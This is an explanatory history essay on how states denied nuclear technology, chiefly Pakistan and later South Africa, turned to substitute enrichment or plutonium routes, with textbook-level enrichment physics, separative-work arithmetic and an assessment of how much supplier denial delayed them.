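# How states denied nuclear and missile technology switched to other routes, and what the switch cost them

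## Routes to a weapon and what suppliers can withhold

Supplier denial is the refusal by states or firms to sell a technology, material or service to a particular buyer. Governments have used it since the 1950s to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, since the 1980s to slow the spread of missiles, and in the 2020s to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. Some buyers gave up, while others turned to substitution, using a different process, a poorer material or an older design to reach the same goal. Iraq, for example, tried to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that the United States had abandoned soon after the Second World War.

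Switching to a substitute route can delay a state by years, or it may only make the work less efficient. The delay is the time between the date the state would have reached its goal without denial and the date it actually did. The loss of efficiency is the extra money, power, staff or machines that each unit of output takes on the substitute route. A government that refuses a sale usually hopes for delay, but it may only make the other country spend more on electricity. The result depends a good deal on how the technology works.

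### Two sources of fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split readily and can sustain a chain reaction. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, ranks producing this material as the most difficult stage of a weapons programme. The material usually comes from one of two sources.

One route to a weapon uses uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (atomic variety) that sustains the reaction, and almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) starts at 20 percent, and weapons programmes usually aim for about 90, as Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko explain in *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (2007). Most of the effort goes into the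 lowest levels of enrichment, when the plant still has a great mass of uranium-238 to remove, so even a plant built for reactor fuel worries other governments.

The other source is plutonium, which a state has to make. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. The spent fuel contains this plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste, and a reprocessing plant must separate it chemically. This route needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant but not necessarily enrichment, since some reactors run on natural uranium.

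So suppliers have only a few kinds of installation to worry about. Anthony and colleagues find an extremely strong correlation between owning enrichment or reprocessing plants and actively seeking nuclear weapons. But a state that cannot buy the technology for one route may still try the other. In 1960, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the American nuclear programme, compared the two routes in papers that appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Reactors had a proven record, but they took more labour, more specialised equipment and more uranium than centrifuges, and they were hard to hide. The staff judged enrichment by centrifuge "slightly more attractive".

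### How the enrichment processes work

The two uranium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so every process that has worked on a large scale separates them by their difference in mass, which is a little over one percent. *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Allan Krass, 1983) explains the physics of each process.

In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas against a barrier full of tiny pores. Lighter molecules move slightly faster on average, so they meet the pores more often and pass through in slightly greater numbers. One pass separates the molecules very little, so a diffusion plant repeats the step about 1,400 times to make ordinary reactor fuel. Most of the plant's electricity goes to compressing and cooling the gas at each stage.

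Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) separates uranium isotopes as individual ions, or charged atoms. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of these ions through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different places. Calutrons produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb from feed that other plants had slightly enriched. The United States shut the calutrons down a few months later.

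A gas centrifuge spins the gas in a cylinder, and the heavier molecules gather towards the wall. Each machine handles very little gas but separates it far better than a diffusion stage does. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a centrifuge plant may need only 10 to 20 stages, each with many machines running in parallel. Aerodynamic processes get a similar effect by driving the gas at high speed round a very tight curve, so that the heavier part drifts to the outside. They need thousands of stages to make reactor fuel and use even more power than diffusion.

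### Measuring the work

Engineers compare these plants by the separative work unit (SWU). It rests on a "value function", which gives each kilogram of uranium a score according to how far its two isotopes are from an even mixture:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. A half-and-half mixture scores zero, and the score climbs as the uranium becomes purer in either direction. The separative work is the total score of what leaves the plant minus the score of what went in:

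SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of reactor fuel at 4 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, leaving 0.25 percent in the waste. Because the feed must contain as much uranium-235 as the fuel and waste combined, the plant needs 8.13 kg of feed and leaves 7.13 kg of waste. The scores are 2.92 for the product, 5.96 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. The product scores below the feed because 4 percent is closer to an even mixture, so the gain comes from the much larger mass of waste. The total is 2.92 + 7.13 × 5.96 − 8.13 × 4.87, or about 5.8 SWU. For fuel at 5 percent, the same method gives 7.9 SWU, which matches the World Nuclear Association's published figure.

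Multiplying 5.8 SWU by the association's figures for electricity shows how far apart the routes lie.

| Process | Electricity per SWU | Electricity for 1 kg of 4 percent fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuge | 40–50 kWh | about 230–290 kWh |
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400–2,500 kWh | about 14,000–14,500 kWh |
| Aerodynamic (South Africa's plant) | about 10,000 kWh | about 58,000 kWh |
| Electromagnetic | about ten times diffusion | about 140,000–145,000 kWh |

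Diffusion uses roughly 50 to 60 times as much electricity as a modern centrifuge plant to make the same fuel, and the calutron roughly 500 to 600 times as much. These comparisons are with mature commercial centrifuge plants, and a newcomer's first centrifuges would probably be less efficient. Electricity is only part of the cost of production, though a large part for diffusion. At Paducah, the last American diffusion plant, it made up 70 percent.

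### What a supplier can refuse

The simplest thing for suppliers to withhold is a complete, ready-to-run plant. The Office of Technology Assessment found that by 1993, export controls and inspection requirements had made such plants very difficult for a would-be weapons state to buy. A state that builds its own plant still needs components, which suppliers can also withhold, along with materials such as uranium or the heavy water that some reactors use.

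Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, are harder to police. Ordinary factories worldwide use precision machine tools and specialised furnaces, and a seller may not know where an order will end up.

Suppliers can withhold only some of the knowledge a programme needs. The basic principles have been public for decades, but suppliers can still withhold experience, including the experience of what fails. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that foreign specialists could greatly speed up a programme by filling gaps in its knowledge and steering it away from designs that would never work. It also estimated that a full-scale domestic programme, especially a secret one without outside expertise, could cost 10 to 50 times as much as a minimal programme that worked largely in the open or with technical help. Part of the difference comes from secrecy and a larger arsenal,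 so it overstates the cost of denial alone.

Controls are also tighter on the methods that suppliers use and value. According to the same study, some older enrichment technologies, including the calutron, had been easier to obtain. A buyer denied the best process is therefore likely to find an obsolete one less well guarded.

### How the controls began

In 1954 Brazil's government tried to buy three small centrifuges from a firm in West Germany, which was still under Allied occupation. William Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, reconstructs the episode from declassified American files. The machines had so little capacity that they would have needed many years to make enough material for one bomb. The State Department nevertheless judged the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the occupation authorities refused it. By 1960, however, Brazil had bought several centrifuges.

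By then the centrifuge looked more serious. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, had reproduced a simple and reliable design at the University of Virginia. In February 1960 the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, an AEC contractor, reported that a small secret plant would "not be too difficult" to build. It would fit in a modest building and draw about four megawatts, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a diffusion plant. Meanwhile, West German and Dutch researchers were openly developing centrifuges for commercial use.

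The AEC's chairman, John McCone, wanted the three European governments with centrifuge programmes to classify the research. He doubted that it would work, since an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop the machine by itself, but he thought it "worth trying". British experts objected that enough research was already public for a country to build inefficient centrifuges that could still produce HEU, so secrecy would keep only the better machine out of reach. The American, British, Dutch and West German governments still agreed to classify the research in 1960 and 1961, in what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement". By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearance for centrifuge information, against 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. The secret lasted until the mid-1970s, when the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole designs in the Netherlands.

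India's nuclear test of May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) notes that the reactor had no international safeguards (inspections and accounting to detect military use), partly because the deal predated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs them. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well. His department then brought together seven exporters, including the Soviet Union and a reluctant France, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

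The members agreed guidelines in 1975, and the IAEA published them in 1978. Exports of listed items would require safeguards, and members would show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines were voluntary and weaker than several members wanted. France did not want to look like part of a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and it would not make sales conditional on safeguards over everything nuclear in the buyer's country. George Vest of the US State Department wrote at the time that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development (his paper is reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, 2014).

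The Nuclear Suppliers Group's original guidelines left out dual-use goods. The group stopped meeting regularly in 1978 and resumed only in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. It adopted dual-use guidelines the following year. Stewart argues that the gap did harm. The British government knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods, but because it had no forum in which to raise the matter, it took several years to arrange controls on particular items. In 1987 missile-exporting states set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which Rakesh Sood of the Observer Research Foundation notes is also informal and has no treaty behind it.

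### When a poor route costs years

A simple piece of arithmetic, drawn up for comparing the cases and taken from no source, separates delay from expense:

time to a goal = development time + quantity needed ÷ (machines × output per machine)

Development time runs from the decision to start until the machines work reliably together. The quantity can be separative work, kilograms of plutonium or, for an AI model, the amount of computation used to train it.

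Enriching a year's fuel for a large civilian power reactor, for example, takes about 140,000 SWU. If each centrifuge yields 50 SWU a year, 2,800 of them can do this in one year. Suppose suppliers block that machine and the buyer has to use one that yields 5 SWU a year, the bottom of the range Krass gave for centrifuges of the early 1980s. The buyer can still finish in one year if it pays for 28,000 machines, ten times as many. If it can build and power only 2,800, the work takes ten years instead of one.

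A substitute might instead be as productive as the original but take three years longer to develop. Extra machines can shorten only the one-year production period, so the buyer loses at least two years however much it spends.

The effect of a refusal therefore depends on which term it changes. Withholding knowledge lengthens development. A poorer material lowers the output of each machine, but this causes little delay if the buyer can add more machines. The delay becomes serious when something else, such as a scarce component or a weak power grid, limits how many machines the buyer can run.

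The wartime United States is the clearest case of a state that could pursue several routes at once. Nobody was denying it technology, but it did not know which process would work first. Krass describes how builders had finished more than a third of the Oak Ridge diffusion plant by June 1944, at a cost of $281 million, before anyone had solved the problem of the barrier on which the process depended. Nearby, in less than eight months, workers put up more than 2,000 tall columns for another process, which raised the share of uranium-235 to only 0.89 percent. That plant fed the calutrons and closed within a month of Hiroshima. This approach was absurd by any commercial standard, but it saved time. The centrifuge, which would later prove far cheaper to run, did not help the project because the trial machines kept breaking down and development took too long.

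The formula leaves out the time a new cascade, a chain of linked stages, needs to fill with material and settle before it delivers anything useful. For most processes this takes weeks or months at worst. Krass cites one chemical process that would need 30 to 40 years to reach 90 percent, and building more such plants side by side would not shorten that time.

### The date that nobody observed

Any claim about how long denial delayed a state compares the date it reached a milestone, such as first producing highly enriched uranium (HEU), with the date it would have done so if suppliers had not refused. Historians can often establish the first date, but the second is counterfactual and has to be argued for or estimated.

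A state's use of an inefficient process is, by itself, weak evidence that denial forced the choice, because states also choose such processes freely. In 1973 France picked gaseous diffusion for its large new plant at Tricastin, although many specialists already thought the centrifuge more promising. Diffusion was proven, and France knew how to build it. Had France been under embargo, the same choice would look like an effect of denial.

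A programme may also stall because its managers are poor, its money runs out or its leaders lose interest, so slow progress alone doesn't show that export controls worked. In *Nuclear Trade Controls*, Fred McGoldrick describes a long dispute between those who stress a country's motives for wanting the bomb and those who stress its access to know-how and equipment, and he thinks both have a point. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that restrictions "can retard proliferation" but thought the main long-run barriers lay in institutions and in how a state sees its own security. If so, some of the delay credited to export controls would have happened without them.

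Buying the refused technology would not always have been quicker. A foreign plant can arrive late, and it usually comes with inspectors. A state that is denied a plant and builds its own may reach a weapon sooner than it would have with the import.

In 1964 Union Carbide made one of the earliest estimates of how long other countries would need to build a centrifuge plant with and without knowledge of American work. According to the National Security Archive's summary, highly industrial countries would need 8 years without that knowledge and 5 with it, while countries with some industry would need about 9 years without it and about 7 with it. Non-industrial countries could not build a plant alone, but might manage in about 9 years with foreign advisers, American know-how and imported equipment. By these estimates, secrecy would delay countries with at least some industry by two or three years,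 and non-industrial countries by much longer.

These were a contractor's forecasts, and they may have overestimated the time needed. According to R. Scott Kemp, who has studied the history of the centrifuge, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people took only 15 months to master the machine, make all its parts in-house and run a cascade at 80 percent efficiency. The team ran only a small cascade, which is much less than a plant, and it worked from Zippe's Soviet design. Its speed suggests that the 5-year estimate was too long for a country with that knowledge, but is little help in estimating how long a country without it would have taken.

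## Pakistan: from a French plutonium plant to centrifuges, 1972 to 1998

Pakistan set out to build a bomb from plutonium but built its first from highly enriched uranium. Its centrifuge work began about three years before France, under American pressure, cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant in 1978, so the cancellation did not prompt that work. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, gives roughly the opposite order, in which Pakistan lost the French contract and then, through A. Q. Khan, opened "a new path to a nuclear weapon".

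### The plan for plutonium

In January 1972, a month after Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war with India, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered the country's nuclear scientists in Multan and reportedly asked them for a bomb within three years. Perkovich (2006), in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?*, finds that Bhutto had expected an Indian bomb since 1964, and in 1965 Bhutto said that Pakistanis would "eat grass" if necessary to get one of their own. India's nuclear test in May 1974 made the existing programme more urgent.

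Pakistan had one power reactor, near Karachi, which Canada had supplied and the IAEA inspected, but Pakistan could not separate plutonium from the spent fuel. In 1973 the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission hired a Belgian firm to build a pilot reprocessing plant, and it was soon negotiating with a French company for an industrial one at Chashma, in the Punjab. According to Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini (2015), in *Pakistan's Chashma Plutonium Separation Plant*, the French plant would handle 100 tonnes of fuel a year, about what the Karachi reactor discharged. Lewis (2007), in *Pakistan Completing Reprocessing Facility*, cites early estimates that the plant could yield 100 to 200 kg of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs or more.

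Pakistan's plans for the plant are still disputed. Munir Ahmad Khan, who chaired the commission from 1972 to 1991, told Perkovich years later that he never planned to take plutonium from foreign-built plants, and that his engineers would learn from them and then build parallel plants of their own. Perkovich thinks Pakistan would more likely have used whatever it could get away with. Which account is right affects any estimate of what Pakistan lost through the French cancellation.

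### Khan and the centrifuge

India's test made the French deal harder to close. Suppliers were tightening their rules, and France now insisted on IAEA safeguards, which Pakistan had hoped to avoid. By 1975 Bhutto was frustrated with the pace of the talks.

By then Bhutto had another offer, from A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch engineering firm that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium. Khan wrote to Bhutto in September 1974 offering his services, and the two men met that December.

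In *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb*, which draws on Munir Khan's private papers, Ahmed (2022) argues that the commission had already chosen the centrifuge before the letter arrived. In February 1975 Bhutto authorised the commission to set up a centrifuge laboratory at Chaklala. That year Munir Khan ordered his staff to stockpile, within two years, all the equipment and materials the project would need, because he could see suppliers cutting off sales.

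Perkovich dates A. Q. Khan's return to January 1976. Khan brought blueprints for a Urenco plant, knowledge of which European firms made what and, by one Pakistani account, components of at least one centrifuge. His newspaper memoir, *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, puts the decision to stay in December 1976. That is hard to reconcile with Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), which places him in Beijing with a Pakistani delegation that September.

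A. Q. Khan spent about six months as an adviser to the commission, found its bureaucracy unbearable and threatened to leave. Bhutto made the enrichment project independent and put him in charge. The team built its main plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Like the builders of the wartime American plants, it overlapped the stages of the work, buying equipment, making prototypes, setting up a pilot plant and designing the main plant at the same time.

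### France withdraws

The American campaign against the Chashma plant began in earnest in 1976. On 13 February Sonnenfeldt, a senior State Department official, sent Henry Kissinger a memorandum marked "very urgent" (Sonnenfeldt 1976). It warned that the IAEA's board would take up the plant's safeguards agreement on 23 February and that the French needed to know of any American objections. France and Pakistan went ahead in March, after Bhutto gave in on safeguards. President Ford asked Bhutto in a letter that month to reconsider. In August Kissinger offered about 100 attack aircraft if Pakistan dropped the plant, but Bhutto refused.

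France, already uneasy about the sale, announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants after Pakistan's, and hinted that it would not mind if Pakistan cancelled. Canada stopped supplying fuel for the Karachi reactor, though a Pakistani plant at Kundian has since made fuel for it. Early in 1977 British ministers learned that France was willing to cancel but that Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its March election, according to the archive summary of *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), a Foreign Office file. Work continued at the site of the reprocessing plant.

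General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in July 1977, and in September the United States cut off development aid over the reprocessing deal. France then proposed altering the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that could not be used directly in a bomb. Zia refused, which convinced the French that he wanted a nuclear weapon. According to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), France decided against the sale in early 1978, Washington learned of the decision at the end of May, and Pakistan announced the cancellation on 23 August.

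The State Department hoped to persuade Congress to restore aid, so it wanted more than Pakistan's word that the deal was off. On 7 September it told the Paris embassy, in the cable *Next Steps on Pakistan Reprocessing Deal* (1978), that a coming meeting between its envoy Gerard Smith and the French adviser André Jacomet would be a good chance to obtain official assurances. The French refused to make a public announcement because they feared a row at home. But *Update on French Pakistani Reprocessing Situation* (1978), a report by the embassy, records that Jacomet told American diplomats on 21 September that the decision was "final".

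Two French technicians were still at Chashma in November, working on the civil engineering and keeping Paris informed. Jacomet now had evidence that Pakistan would try to finish the plant alone. The State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978) records his view that this would take "much longer" and that Pakistan might find the sensitive technology "difficult and perhaps impossible" to develop.

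### Replacement, hedge or rival?

The two efforts overlapped for most of the decade:

| Date | Plutonium | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1974 | Talks with France; work starts on a small reprocessing plant, New Labs | A. Q. Khan writes to Bhutto |
| February 1975 | French talks drag on | Bhutto authorises a centrifuge laboratory |
| January 1976 | Safeguards agreement nears completion | A. Q. Khan returns |
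| March 1976 | France and Pakistan go ahead with Chashma | Centrifuge project under way |
| Early 1978 | France decides to withdraw | Pilot work continues |
| 6 April 1978 | French decision still secret | First enrichment, by A. Q. Khan's account |
| 23 August 1978 | Pakistan announces the cancellation | Kahuta project under way |

The date of the first enrichment comes from a television interview that Aftergood (2009) reported in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*. If the date is right, Pakistani centrifuges were separating isotopes more than four months before Pakistan announced that the French plant would not go ahead, so the centrifuge project cannot have begun as a replacement for it.

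Ahmed calls the two routes complementary and says that only the priority given to each changed over time. Fair (2023), a review of his book, notes that Munir Khan was Ahmed's uncle and that many of Ahmed's interviews came through that connection. Ahmed might well want to show that the commission thought of the centrifuge before A. Q. Khan did. But Perkovich also says Bhutto recruited A. Q. Khan before the French deal went through, so the sequence doesn't depend on Ahmed's account.

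Denial still contributed to the switch. Perkovich argues that tighter controls after 1974 made the plutonium route look slow just as A. Q. Khan was offering another route. Munir Khan ordered stockpiling because he expected refusals that had not yet come. This evidence suggests that the centrifuge project began as a hedge against denial, well before the denial usually credited with causing it.

The enrichment project soon became a rival to the plutonium program as well. A. Q. Khan had denounced Munir Khan's leadership and his plutonium plans to Bhutto from the start. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, describes Zia playing the two men against each other. After France pulled out, Munir Khan wanted to finish Chashma without help. Ahmed says that two of Zia's advisers, Ghulam Ishaq Khan and Agha Shahi, used this to try to get Munir Khan dismissed. By A. Q. Khan's own account, the same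 two advisers sat on the three-man board that oversaw the enrichment project. Pakistan effectively abandoned Chashma in 1980 because of this feud as well as the French withdrawal.

### Controls on centrifuge parts

When France cancelled the Chashma plant, it denied Pakistan a single large facility. Restrictions on centrifuge parts were a separate measure and came later, after Pakistan had already bought many of them.

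In 1978 British customs officials noticed a pattern of suspicious orders, including some for inverters, electrical units that centrifuges need. Inverters were not on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list because they were dual-use goods. According to the National Security Archive, Britain acted too late to keep the technology from Pakistan, whose engineers soon learned to copy it. British officials also feared that a refusal so soon after the French one would further damage relations with Pakistan, according to the summary of *Page 121 from FCO 372113* (2023).

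In November 1978 Britain announced controls on inverters and asked other suppliers to do the same. The United States asked twelve governments to keep reprocessing equipment and other sensitive technology from Pakistan. The replies, collected by the National Security Archive (2011), were mostly polite. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there.

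By August 1981 American diplomats had made about 300 such approaches. Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed them that month and judged the campaign "relatively successful", more so against enrichment than reprocessing. It had stopped shipments of Swiss centrifuge rotors and French bellows, though 1,000 bellows had already gone through. Williamson said that forcing Pakistan to make things for itself would delay it, because the country was short of engineers and managers.

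American intelligence analysts had been more pessimistic in January 1979. They thought Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical designs, plans and expertise, and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" the work. The two judgements are partly compatible. Williamson could count the shipments that never arrived, but a blocked shipment causes little delay if the buyer can make the part or find it elsewhere. A. Q. Khan claimed that his team switched to home production when the embargoes came, even for sophisticated electrical and vacuum equipment. Both men were describing their own success, and neither gave a figure for the time lost.

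The Pakistanis also had not obtained the Dutch designs that kept centrifuges from vibrating until they crashed, so they had to solve that problem themselves. The incomplete theft therefore slowed them, regardless of any effect the later controls had.

China made up for some of what Western suppliers refused. *Unredacted*, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, says that Beijing supplied uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, in return for Pakistani help with a Chinese enrichment plant. In 1978, British officials did not know whether Pakistan was building or buying a plant to make this gas. The State Department wrote that November that it did not believe China would help Pakistan towards a nuclear capability. Because of China's help, Pakistan's progress is a poor guide to what a complete embargo would have done.

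### The forecasts and the outcome

American and British officials made predictions as the evidence came in. The British prediction is in *Page 135 from FCO 372113*, a page from the Foreign Office's 1978 file on Pakistan, and the American ones are in the National Security Archive's papers.

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | US intelligence | No weapon before 1980, and then only with extensive foreign help |
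| December 1975 | US intelligence | A plutonium device as early as 1978, given a reprocessing plant |
| April 1978 | CIA | Even a very crude device "probably many years away" |
| 1978 | British officials | Material for one device by 1981 at the earliest; four to five years to complete the project |
| January 1979 | US intelligence | Plutonium for one device by 1982; a test with HEU by 1983, more likely 1984 |

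A. Q. Khan says that Kahuta reached 90 percent enrichment by early 1983, and that his laboratory carried out successful cold tests, trials of a complete device without weapons-grade uranium, in 1983 and early 1984. On 10 December 1984 he wrote to Zia that Pakistan could detonate a weapon at a week's notice. Khan had reason to claim an early date, but the National Security Archive, citing the physicist David Albright, also gives 1983 as the year Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. Perkovich dates a rudimentary weapon capability later, to 1987, so it is less clear when Pakistan had a usable bomb than when it had the material for one.

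The CIA study of April 1978 looks the worst of the five. CIA analysts finished it twenty days after A. Q. Khan first enriched uranium, but they wrote almost entirely about plutonium and missed the enrichment route. They expected the odds of any Pakistani explosive programme to "sharply diminish" if the French deal collapsed. They thought a crude home-made reprocessing plant could take five years, and their pessimism about plutonium held up well.

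The British gave 1981 as the earliest possible date, so the gap between it and the actual date of 1983 doesn't mean the project was delayed by two years. Their estimate of four to five years for the whole project pointed to 1982 or 1983, which was about right. The American forecast of January 1979 was closer still, even though nearly all of the 300 diplomatic approaches came after it. Either the forecasters had allowed for tighter controls or the controls added little delay, and it is unclear from the published record which.

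Pakistan took about eight years to get from authorising the laboratory in February 1975 to producing weapons-grade uranium in early 1983. In 1964, Union Carbide had estimated that a country with some industry would need about nine years without American know-how and about seven with it. If those estimates applied to Pakistan, the stolen designs would have saved it roughly two years. But Pakistan may have belonged in the company's non-industrial group, in which case the designs saved it much more time.

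Pakistan did not test a weapon until 28 May 1998, seventeen days after India began its own tests. It claimed six explosions to India's five, though outsiders are unsure how many devices it set off. The reasons for the long wait were mostly political, not technical. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and was soon sending it arms and money. A. Q. Khan recalls that Zia's government decided not to risk this aid by testing. Treating all the years to 1998 as delay caused by denial would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

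### What the lost plant cost

Whether France's withdrawal delayed the bomb depends on whether Pakistan would have complied with safeguards, because the Karachi reactor was under inspection and the Chashma plant would have been too.

Pakistan might have built a device sooner with plutonium if it was ready to cheat. The CIA thought it might succeed in diverting spent fuel from Karachi. The December 1975 forecast of a device by 1978 assumed a working reprocessing plant, but when France cancelled in 1978, the main building was unfinished and no major separation equipment had arrived. American analysts later thought Pakistan might have enough plutonium for one device by 1982 even without France. If a completed French plant had allowed the same date, the plutonium route would have been about a year faster than the uranium route. Pakistan would also have been breaking its agreements in a plant that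 international inspectors visited.

If Pakistan meant to respect the safeguards, as Munir Khan maintained, it needed a reactor of its own. He had planned one in 1972. Ahmed says that work on it started in 1986, at Khushab in the Punjab. *Pakistan's Bomb*, a review by Hibbs (2008) of three books on the programme, traces the project to the early 1980s. The reactor started up in April 1998. If the commission had begun in 1976 and taken the roughly 12 years that Ahmed's dates imply, it would have had a reactor in 1988 and would still have had to separate the plutonium. By 1988 Pakistan had been enriching uranium to weapons grade for five years.

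Losing the French plant probably delayed Pakistan's first bomb by a year or two at most, and quite possibly not at all. It also didn't leave Pakistan with an inferior process, since the centrifuge was the most economical proven way to enrich uranium.

The effect on Pakistan's plutonium programme was larger, but the lack of the French plant was not always what delayed the work. Several years after the cancellation, Pakistan finished New Labs, the small reprocessing plant near Rawalpindi that it had begun outside safeguards in 1974. Its capacity was about a tenth of that planned for Chashma, but this was enough to reprocess fuel from the first Khushab reactor, which Hibbs estimates could provide about 10 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, perhaps enough for one bomb. Until that reactor started up in 1998, Pakistan had no significant supply of spent fuel free of inspection, so it would have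 had little fuel to process in a larger plant unless it broke its agreements.

The shortage of reprocessing capacity became serious only after 2000, when Pakistan began building three more reactors at Khushab. Pakistan expanded New Labs and went back to Chashma, where the French had left what one American official called "an empty shell". Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini report that the French company had handed over substantial design information before 1978, and that Pakistan built on it when work resumed, with the help of illegal purchases and possibly secret Chinese assistance. In 2015 they judged from satellite images that the plant might be operating.

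Problems inside Pakistan, as well as foreign refusals, delayed work on both routes. The Arms Control Association's review of Feroz Hassan Khan's history *Eating Grass* lists internal obstacles including abrupt changes of government, purges of Bengali and Ahmadi staff, and the feud between the two laboratories.

### Could suppliers have stopped it?

All three books that Hibbs reviewed suggest that firm and timely action by Western governments could have ended either Pakistan's programme or A. Q. Khan's later smuggling. Their chief witness, the former CIA analyst Richard Barlow, said of the smuggling network, "We clearly could have shut it down." Those who think the programme could have been stopped usually point to Khan's years in the Netherlands, where the authorities suspected him of spying in 1975 but did not stop him.

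Cleary is more cautious. He accepts that Pakistan would have been hard to stop but thinks Washington never used all its leverage. In 1976 the Ford administration held back a sale of attack aircraft but left other military aid alone. The next year President Carter balked at a package of arms, economic aid and help in financing a French power reactor, which his officials hoped would persuade Bhutto to give up reprocessing. South Korea, by contrast, had abandoned its plans for a French reprocessing plant when the United States put the whole alliance in question.

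Hibbs doubts that the comparison holds. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their survival, so American officials could walk into their laboratories and shut down work. Pakistan did not depend on the United States in this way. It had also stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, so the IAEA had no mandate to act. Hibbs adds that the agency did have a mandate in Iran after 2003, but it and its member states had still failed to halt enrichment there by 2008. He could not find in the three books, which total nearly 1,300 pages, what governments should have done.

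Perkovich reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks no single action would have ended the programme, because Pakistan's leaders were determined to match India and no American security guarantee would have changed that. The only hope was to deny them the means. Washington would have needed much tighter export controls worldwide and cooperation from China, but China was helping Pakistan. American and Canadian diplomats spent years trying to stop the French plant, which was becoming something of a decoy, while A. Q. Khan imported what he needed for enrichment.

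American officials reached much the same view at the time. In March 1979 the ambassador in Islamabad, Arthur Hummel, wrote that supplier controls would only "buy time". According to Burr (2019) in *Maintain Impediments*, by mid-1979 Washington was settling for slowing the programme and would take a tough line only if Pakistan conducted a nuclear test.

The argument that suppliers could have stopped Pakistan is strongest for the period before A. Q. Khan went home. Arresting him in 1975 would have deprived Pakistan of much of his technical knowledge and his list of suppliers, though if Ahmed is right the commission would have continued its own centrifuge project, presumably more slowly. By 1978 controls could at best delay a project that already had its designs and many of its parts. Few people had been looking for such a project before then. In 1974 American intelligence had judged that a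 secret centrifuge programme was "highly unlikely" to get going "without our getting some indications of it".

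## South Africa, Brazil and Argentina: enrichment by less efficient processes, 1970 to 1991

Pakistan lost its French plant but still obtained the best enrichment process then in use, the centrifuge, because A. Q. Khan had brought home stolen designs. Without such designs, South Africa developed its own aerodynamic process, Brazil bought a similar one from West Germany, and Argentina secretly built a gaseous diffusion plant. All three processes use far more electricity than centrifuges do.

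Paul (1996), in *Strengthening the Non-Proliferation Regime*, dates US nuclear sanctions against South Africa to 1975–82 and those against Brazil and Argentina to 1978–81. He counts none of them as much of a success, because the three governments did not change their policies or accept inspection of all their nuclear plants. South Africa and Brazil had already chosen their enrichment processes before these sanctions began.

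### South Africa's vortex tube

South Africa mined uranium alongside its gold and hoped to earn more by enriching the uranium before selling it. According to a 1994 report by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, enrichment work began secretly in a small warehouse in central Pretoria, and by the end of 1967 scientists had enriched uranium on a laboratory scale. The cabinet could not afford both this project and a home-designed reactor, so it dropped the reactor.

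Nobody was refusing South Africa fuel at the time. *Into the Cold War*, a history of the country's nuclear industry, recounts that the United States renewed its nuclear cooperation agreement in 1967 for another ten years and kept supplying highly enriched uranium for Safari-1, a research reactor near Pretoria. But fewer governments had been willing to sign open contracts with South Africa since the Sharpeville massacre of 1960. The cabinet wanted a fuel supply that foreigners could not cut off, so South Africa's enrichment project, like Pakistan's centrifuge project, began as a precaution.

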